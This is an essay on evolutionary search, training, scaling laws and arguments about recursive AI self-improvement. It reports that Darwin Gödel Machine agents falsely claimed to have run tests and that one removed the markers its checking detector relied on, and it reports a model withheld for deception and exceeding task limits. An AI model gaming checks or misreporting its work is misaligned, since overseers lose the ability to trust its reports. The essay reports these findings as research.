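Rewarding intermediate stages does not help if the reward leads the search away from the solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The obvious way to score a network is by how close the robot gets to the goal before time runs out. But their harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the robot had to move away from the goal to get out of one, which lowered its score.

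Their alternative, called novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far its final position is from the nearest places where other robots have ended up, including those in an archive of unusual earlier attempts. A robot that crashes in a new corner gets a good score, and one that repeats an old crash does not. Once robots have visited all the easy places, the only way to do something new is to get better at steering. Lehman and Stanley also ran the same program with random scores for comparison:

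| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress did no better than rewarding nothing in particular. Even on the medium maze, which both methods always solved, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding progress needed about 56,000.

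The last row shows the limits of the method. With the outer walls gone, a robot could end up somewhere new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search did well in the closed maze because there were only so many places to go, and one of them was the goal. The range of things a program could do has no such bound, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with intelligence.

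Other researchers have tried to imitate nature more closely by building artificial worlds with no goal except survival. In one of them, Tierra, self-copying programs evolved parasites, and then hosts immune to them. But Tierra and similar worlds all had trouble continuing to produce new things, and nobody knows for certain what they lacked.

### A language model that proposes the changes

In Avida, most mutations are harmful or make no difference, because the computer picks them blindly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gets its changes from large language models instead. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a combination of evolutionary computation and code that language models write. One round works roughly like this:

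1. A user has supplied a working program, marked the parts that may change, and written an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from its store and gives them to a language model together with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. It often starts with quick tests, so that it does not waste time on hopeless candidates.
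5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions, tries to keep a variety of them, and starts another round.

One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their time on this operation, so even a small saving is valuable. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48, even when the numbers are complex. It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods, rather than evolving the method itself. It started from a standard search program that people had written, and scored each version by the best method that version found. When its developers tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about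 a fifth.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that one circuit the system proposed was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the next generation of chips. The system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It improved a neural network that looks for workable ways to run an electricity grid, so that the network found one in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. It also cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent and designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

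Nearly all of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate by itself, and AlphaEvolve usually starts with a program that already works. Google has offered it for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026. These customers also provide "a baseline algorithm" and the goals, as Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

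A search can score candidates by proving things about them instead of running them. Today's computers can test quantum programs only on small or restricted cases, so a trial run cannot show whether a large one works. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a system in which teams of AI agents write quantum programs and use the proof checker Lean to prove that the programs are correct and what resources they need. The agents share what they learn through wikis and discuss ideas at conferences. Their programs improved on earlier ones by a factor of 290 in quantum arithmetic and by factors of 11 and 8 in simulations for fusion and photochemistry. The abstract does not describe the search as evolutionary, but as in an evolutionary search, one part of the system proposes candidates and another part checks them.

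Informed guesses greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands of candidates, whereas a population in Avida went through more than ten million to get one logical function. AlphaEvolve needs fewer because its language models learned from human-written code what kinds of changes are worth trying. Its success is good evidence that search can find things its builders did not know. But because it relies on informed guesses, it is poor evidence that blind variation could produce a mind with a reasonable amount of computation.

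### Evolving parts of an AI

Some researchers have used similar searches to improve AI itself. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tries the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks it solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a test in several programming languages.

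The archive kept agents that were not the best so far, and some ancestors of the final winner had scored worse than their own parents, much like the programs in Avida. A version that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent improved much less. The search improved the tools and procedures around the agents' language model, such as the way an agent edits files or checks several attempts at a solution, but the model itself never changed.

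Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent can score well without meeting the goal the score is meant to measure. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers asked the system to evolve a fix. They measured success by looking for special markers that appear when an agent actually uses a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, even though its instructions told it not to.

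In another project, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used computers to discover a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards such as points in a game. People normally write the rule for how the program should change after each success or failure. Oh and colleagues let a population of learners play many games while a separate network determined how the learners changed, and they adjusted that network so that the learners scored more. The resulting rule beat every human-designed one on a standard set of 57 Atari games. A rule they found this way also outperformed several leading methods on difficult games not used in the search.

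This result is more general than a faster circuit, because a learning rule can help with tasks nobody had in mind when searching for it. But the researchers still supplied the games, the scores and the networks that did the learning. They also adjusted the rule the way people train an ordinary neural network, rather than by random mutation.

### Scoring a mind

Anyone who wants to evolve a general intelligence has to decide what to reward. In nature no one had to decide, because the environment determined which organisms survived and reproduced. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. This is sensible, but the experiments show several ways it could go wrong. If the first test is too hard, every candidate fails it equally and selection can't favour any of them, as happened in the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. If the tests favour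 a kind of cleverness that doesn't lead to general intelligence, the population will get stuck. And a capable enough candidate may find a way to pass the tests without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

Whether a good series of tests exists depends partly on the nature of intelligence. Octopuses and crows suggest that there are many useful stages between a worm and a person, at least for animals, which have bodies to look after. If programs can pass through similar stages, each a small change from the last, a search could in principle move through them without any theory of the mind. But if some stage requires dozens of changes that are useless on their own, more computing power will help very little, because each additional change multiplies the number of combinations to try.

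Nobody has evolved a general intelligence from random programs, and anyone who tried would have to test a great many random changes that fail. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid most of those failures by starting with language models that can already write code. People made those models by training them on human writing, not by mutation and selection.

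## Training a system instead of designing it

The language models that give AlphaEvolve its head start came from training, an idea almost as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a program that could pass for a person in conversation would need at most 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years to write it, if they discarded nothing. He thought a faster method was desirable.

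Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that it would be easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, likening changes to the machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. But he expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it.

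### Gradient descent

Developers today trace a system's weaknesses by calculation. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and predicts that an input *x* will give the output *ax* + *b*. It learns from two examples, in which an input of 1 should give 3 and an input of 2 should give 5. Both parameters start at 0, so both predictions are 0. Adding the squares of the two mistakes gives an error of 3² + 5² = 34.

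Calculus gives the slope of the error for each parameter. At the start it is −26 for *a* and −16 for *b*, which means that raising either one would reduce the error, and raising *a* would reduce it faster. Gradient descent subtracts a fixed fraction of each slope from its parameter. With a fraction of 0.1, *a* becomes 2.6 and *b* becomes 1.6. The procedure then calculates new slopes and repeats:

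| Step | *a* | *b* | Prediction for 1 | Prediction for 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 | 4.20 | 6.80 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 4.28 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 5.22 | 0.09 |

The parameters are approaching the right answer, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, although nothing in the procedure refers to it. The size of the step matters, since a fraction of 0.2 would have raised the error from 34 to 103 on the first step.

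A large network follows the same rule with billions of parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes together, using roughly twice the computation needed to run the network once. In networks with many layers, the slopes can shrink to almost nothing as the algorithm works backward through the layers. This problem, called vanishing gradients, held researchers up for years.

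A blind mutation moves the parameters in a random direction. In a model with *N* parameters, a random step of length 1 has *N* components whose squares add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square averages 1/*N*, and the step typically moves only about 1/√*N* along the direction that reduces the error fastest. It is also as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. The value of 1/√*N* falls from 0.71 with two parameters to about 0.000012 with seven billion, where almost all the movement is perpendicular to the best direction. Keeping the best of thirty random steps only about doubles the distance moved in that direction.

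### Thirty random changes to billions of parameters

This arithmetic seems to rule out training a large language model by random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did it anyway, with a method that works like this:

1. Make thirty copies of an already trained model, each with a small random change to every parameter.
2. Have each copy attempt the same problems and give it a score.
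3. Average the thirty changes, giving positive weight to those that scored above average and negative weight to those that scored below.
4. Add a small multiple of the result to the original model, and start again.

Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with a few million parameters at most. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with standard reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

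| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

They did not know why thirty copies were enough. They suggested a link to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which had found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can improve a trained model as much as adjusting every parameter separately.

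In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles. After a certain point, all thirty randomly changed copies did worse than the original in nearly every round, yet the original kept improving. With so many parameters, random changes drawn at the same scale have almost exactly the same length, and each does about the same general damage. The small differences between the damaged copies still show which directions are better.

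The weighted changes are then averaged. In a simplified mathematical model, the average moves as far in the useful direction as a single weighted change does, but its sideways movement is smaller by a factor of √30. For seven billion parameters, that leaves √(7 × 10<sup>9</sup>/30), or about 15,000 units of sideways movement for every useful unit. The method succeeds because a large trained model can move that far in irrelevant directions without getting noticeably worse. None of the copies is kept, so the method is closer to a very noisy form of gradient descent than to natural selection. When Dailey and colleagues instead kept only the best copy in each round, the model improved more slowly.

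*Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still calls the direct method highly ineffective on models with billions of parameters. It proves that, as the number of parameters grows, even the best random direction in a population ends up nearly at right angles to the ideal one, unless the population grows exponentially. The proof is sound, but a step can be useful even when it points far from the ideal direction, and the Countdown results are evidence against the paper's conclusion. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) has since reported gains with a related method on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

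All these experiments began with an already trained model. Starting from scratch is much harder. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a simple language model from random parameters this way and found that they needed large populations. They tested populations of up to 1,048,576.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained model, kept the best fifty and combined their answers by vote. This did about as well as standard fine-tuning methods for the same amount of computation, though part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The share of random changes that help rises with the size of the model. Around an untrained model, improvements are so rare that random guessing is hopeless, but gradient descent had already brought the large models to a point where almost any search works.

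### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress levels off, and then someone overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

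Sutton thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", too complex to design, and took this as a reason to train systems instead. He concluded that people should stop trying to write those contents down and should build only the methods that can find such complexity, chiefly search and learning.

This account of the history has held up well. Even *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which favours specialised systems, accepts it. The paper argues that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, though the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

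Sutton's lesson is weaker as a rule about how little structure to build in. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Convolution is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites an experiment by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks that respected the relevant physical symmetries kept their advantage as they grew, though Sutton's history would lead us to expect the others to catch up. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) likewise argues that inductive biases help in writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The symmetries of physics are exact and known, but nobody has a comparable list for thought.

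Sutton's reasoning also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. A researcher with a fixed budget may have no alternative to using human knowledge.

### Scaling laws

Developers were willing to spend so much on computation partly because they could predict what it would buy. A language model's error at predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model, the data or the computation grows. For data, the relationship is roughly

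error − floor = *c* × *P*<sup>−*α*</sup>

where *P* is the number of training tokens, the floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, and *c* and *α* are constants that researchers measure. If *α* were 0.1, every tenfold increase in data would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

Researchers used them for years without knowing what sets the exponent *α*. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose an answer for models limited by their data:

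- Tokens that are *n* places apart are less closely related the larger *n* is. The strongest relationship falls off as *n*<sup>−*β*</sup>.
- A sample of *P* tokens contains chance patterns with a strength of about 1/√*P*, which hide any weaker relationship. A model can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about *P*<sup>1/(2*β*)</sup>.
- Knowing the previous *n* tokens leaves some uncertainty about the next one. This falls towards the floor as *n*<sup>−*γ*</sup>.
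- Combining these gives *α* = *γ*/(2*β*).

The researchers measured *β* and *γ* in a collection of short stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The formula matched the learning curves of small models trained on each collection, without any parameters being adjusted to fit. It is not yet known whether the formula holds for the largest models.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contrasts the mainstream view, that the exponents come from patterns in the data, with a newer view that they come from general features of the networks and hardly depend on the details of the data. On the newer view, a better architecture changes *c* but not *α*. This matters for the bitter lesson because if built-in knowledge changes only *c*, a competitor can make up for it with a fixed multiple of the data or computation, but if it improves *α*, the advantage keeps growing. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that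 the exponent did depend on the architecture, but they were studying atoms, and the same may not be true of language.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers could use for decades before Newton explained them. The comparison is apt, and it limits Loosemore's argument, because a builder can forecast one property of a complex system without deriving it from the parts. But the property that scaling laws forecast is a model's average error over a huge amount of text. They don't predict whether the model can do a particular piece of algebra or will lie to a user, and two models with the same average error may differ on either.

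### Is the intelligence borrowed?

Sutton wanted AI that can discover things as people do, rather than AI that contains "what we have discovered". Language models are hard to classify by this standard, because nobody typed in their knowledge but they learned most of it from human writing. Loosemore's defenders can already object that the human mind entered these systems through that writing. On this view, developers have borrowed the intelligence that evolution produced and have not found another way to make it.

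People also learn from existing human knowledge. A child raised without language or teachers would not discover algebra, and education was half of Turing's plan. But children need far less text than the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model, presumably because evolution has already given them a good deal to start with. The model's training text may make up for some of what evolution gave children.

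A system that learns without human examples is a better test. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, published in 2017 by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes one called AlphaGo Zero. It was given the rules of Go but no human games. It started with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. A machine can evidently reach superhuman skill without human examples. However, Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won, whereas nobody can write down the rules of ordinary life so completely.

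Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so no person has to supply solutions to copy. But the Countdown results show that this depends heavily on what the model can already do. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31 to 55 per cent, while the smallest model stayed below 1 per cent. A model that almost never finds a right answer gives the procedure almost nothing to reward. Evolution strategies did better with the smallest model, but they also started with a model trained on text.

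Turing also wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He thought a machine would need to learn through language as well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) shows how little information reward training may add. Training just 13 parameters of a Qwen model, 26 bytes in all, raised its score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 10,000 parameters raised it to 95. Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must have learned nearly everything it needed from text. Harder problems may require more, and a long course of reward training could add abilities that this short one did not.

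The objection is therefore right that today's language models got most of their abilities from text written by people. They may still be able to do more than those people could. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices that was not in any of the text its language models were trained on. The objection also matters less to builders, who are free to use the text that already exists, than to someone who wants to know how intelligence could arise from nothing.

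### Where the complexity went

Training did not make the complexity disappear. Most of it passed from the data into the parameters, where developers understand little of it.

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that researchers know the exact rule by which a network learns and can record every parameter at every step. The network is still hard to understand because its billions of parameters affect one another, and the paper describes a theory that tracks them individually as all but hopeless. It predicts that progress will come instead from simplified cases and statistical laws, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

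Interpretability researchers try to work out what particular parts of a network do, and their most complete explanations cover very small parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models built with most of their connections set to zero, which makes the remaining ones easier to follow. For each task, the researchers looked for a small circuit that could do the job while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. They then worked out by hand how the circuits for three tasks operated, in two models chosen because they looked simple.

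One of these tasks was to close a list with the right number of brackets. The circuit measured how deeply the brackets were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail, and their test confirmed it. Engineers want explanations that can predict previously unseen failures, as this one did. But three tasks in two deliberately simplified models are a tiny part of what a leading system can do. Researchers face a similar gap with scaling laws. Some have measured how a language model's output layer represents tokens, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements support only a particular interpretation of that layer. They do not identify the mechanism that makes the error fall as the whole network grows.

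Developers therefore learn about many of a model's properties by testing it after training. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task.

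OpenAI's developers chose the training methods and could inspect every parameter, but they still had to train the model to find out how often it would deceive people. Engineers in other fields also test what they build and sometimes scrap it, but an aircraft designer can calculate a good deal about how a wing will behave before anyone builds it.

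## Using AI to build better AI when each step is harder

Once people have trained a system they do not understand, they can have it help build the next one. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine already do this on a small scale. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Machines would then master the complexity of minds, so people would not have to.

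However, each step might be harder than the last. In his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam accepts that people could build digital minds. But he thinks the difficulty of designing intelligence probably grows faster than intelligence does, so an AI that improved itself would gain less each time. He compares this to computational chemistry, which began in the 1950s. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since then, yet exact calculations are still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take about *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*.

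### Why the gains shrink

Let an AI's level be the amount of AI research it can do in one round of work, with the whole team that built the first AI at level 1. Suppose that building an AI of level *x* takes *x*² units of effort. If the team can build an AI of level 2, a round of its work must be worth 4 units. The AIs then take over:

- The level 2 AI does twice as much work as the team, 8 units, and builds a successor of level √8, or about 2.8.
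- That successor does 11.3 units of work and builds one of level 3.4.
- The next one reaches 3.7, and later ones get closer and closer to 4.

The AIs never pass level 4, because a level 4 AI does 16 units of work, just enough to build another level 4 AI. The successive gains are 41 per cent, 19 per cent, 9 per cent and so on.

Naam's current text gives nearly the same figures, but in his original essay he said that an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure results from counting a round of the team's work as 1 unit instead of 4. The level 2 AI then does 2 units of work and reaches level √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of 2. But with 1 unit of work the team could only have built an AI of level 1, and Naam assumes it built one of level 2. As *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out, an AI could in any case make a successor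 100 per cent as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. If the effort is *x*³, progress stops at 2.8 times the ability of an entire research team. With *x*<sup>1.5</sup> it stops at 8 times, and with *x*<sup>1.1</sup> at 2,048 times. Naam is right that in this model anything steeper than *x* eventually ends the growth, but the growth can be very large before it ends.

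The model also assumes that every AI starts its successor from scratch and that nobody adds more computers. Changing either assumption removes the ceiling, even with the effort still at *x*²:

| Round | From scratch, fixed resources | Building on earlier work, fixed resources | From scratch, resources grow by half each round | From scratch, resources double each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
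| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 32 |

When each AI builds on earlier work, the level keeps rising by nearly 2 a round, although the percentage gains still shrink. When resources grow by a factor *g* each round, the level eventually grows by the same factor. If the level grows by a factor *f*, the effort needed grows by *f*², while the effort available grows by *f* × *g*, because both the AI and its computers have improved. The two grow at the same rate only if *f* = *g*.

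In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen mainly objects that Naam's argument holds resources fixed. The objection is fair, since AI companies add computing power every year. But an AI that depends on new chips and power stations can improve only as fast as people build them, which is much slower than the sudden take-off Naam was arguing against.

### From hard problems to small effects

Some people draw a stronger conclusion than Naam's, that AI will not matter much at all. Branwen reconstructs their reasoning roughly like this:

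1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. Each AI will therefore make little difference, and so will all of them together.

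Branwen accepts the argument's logic but rejects its premises. Step 1 treats the worst case as typical, although practical methods often avoid it.

Step 3 leaves out constant factors, which are differences in speed between agents that face the same growth in difficulty. Better code and specialised chips can make one agent thousands of times faster than another. Step 3 holds for tasks that take 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where extra speed barely increases the size of problem an agent can handle. But if a task takes *n*² steps, as in Naam's example from chemistry, an agent a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger. A powerful agent can also buy more hardware.

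Branwen objects to step 4 on the grounds that small advantages often decide contests. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at about 2,882. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against him. If every game had a winner, the program would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Branwen's objection to step 5 is that advantages can also accumulate over time. On the last step, a world-class Go player takes more than fifteen years to train, but anyone who has AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, can copy it to another computer.

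People are an example of how diminishing returns can still produce large effects. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Branwen doubts that each additional neuron contributed as much as the one before, yet people have travelled to the moon.

These objections defeat the claim that computational hardness makes AI unimportant. They are less effective against Naam, who expected AI to have an "extremely bright" future and denied only that it would improve itself explosively. In chess, being slightly better than the opponent is enough to win. Designing a better AI doesn't require beating an opponent, so a 5 per cent advantage in research ability may mean only 5 per cent more research. Whether it leads to more than that depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

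### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues from the history of research that it gets harder quickly. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for instance, set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He gives several examples:

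- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent.
- The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's Law survived because companies put in far more people and money.

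The last example helps explain one of Naam's. He observed that Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This feedback loop produced steady doublings and no explosion. Intel looks much like the right-hand column of the table, where the task gets harder, resources grow, and progress stays steady. But Intel's new processors did not make its engineers smarter, so the company is weak evidence about what would happen if the designers also improved.

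Thorstad replies that replacing people with AIs does not bring back the easy discoveries that have already been made. This is true, but AIs could still make discoveries so much faster that they more than make up for it. Even defenders of an intelligence explosion expect diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that several include them in their models. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Chalmers, who took the idea of an explosion seriously, as calling them "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle".

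*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out a model of this kind, in which *A* measures how efficiently an AI uses its computers:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Here *k* is a constant while computing power stays fixed. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, but because they partly duplicate one another's work, their research effort is multiplied by only 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, with *λ* at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the percentage gain from a given effort by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, the percentage growth rate rises by 15 per cent with every doubling of *A*, despite the diminishing returns. If *β* is 0.9, it falls by 13 per cent. Naam's *x*² rule, with each AI building on earlier work, corresponds to *r* = 0. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that *β* is above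 zero, but ruling out acceleration also requires showing that *β* is larger than *λ*.

When *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time under the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this cannot happen if each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time. Suppose AI researchers double computing speeds in two years, then use the faster computers to double them again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling takes at least a month, the pace soon settles at one a month. Speeds would then grow about 4,000-fold every year but remain finite.

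Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He allows that AI may still get "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge despite diminishing returns.

### What researchers have measured

When Thorstad wrote, AI did too little AI research for anyone to measure its effect. Since then, the evaluation organisation METR has measured what AI systems can do and how much they speed up research.

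*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in a January update that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a factor of 3.3 a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and puts the doubling time before that update at about four months, or a factor of eight a year.

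The growth rate is more certain than the length of any one model's time horizon. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours. If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

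A time horizon is also not a measure of research ability, which is what the level *x* stands for in Naam's model. It behaves somewhat like the average time between a machine's failures. Halving a model's rate of mistakes can double its horizon, and a model that made no mistakes on these tasks, most of which involve software, would have an infinite horizon but might still be poor at other things. Newsroom America describes weaker results where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research keeps needing people for this kind of judgement, their work could become the slow tenth in Thorstad's example.

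For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

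METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI accounts for about 0.7 of the current 1.9, or a little under two-fifths of the progress. AI's share of the research work could be larger than that, because AI may do a great deal of routine work that adds little. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

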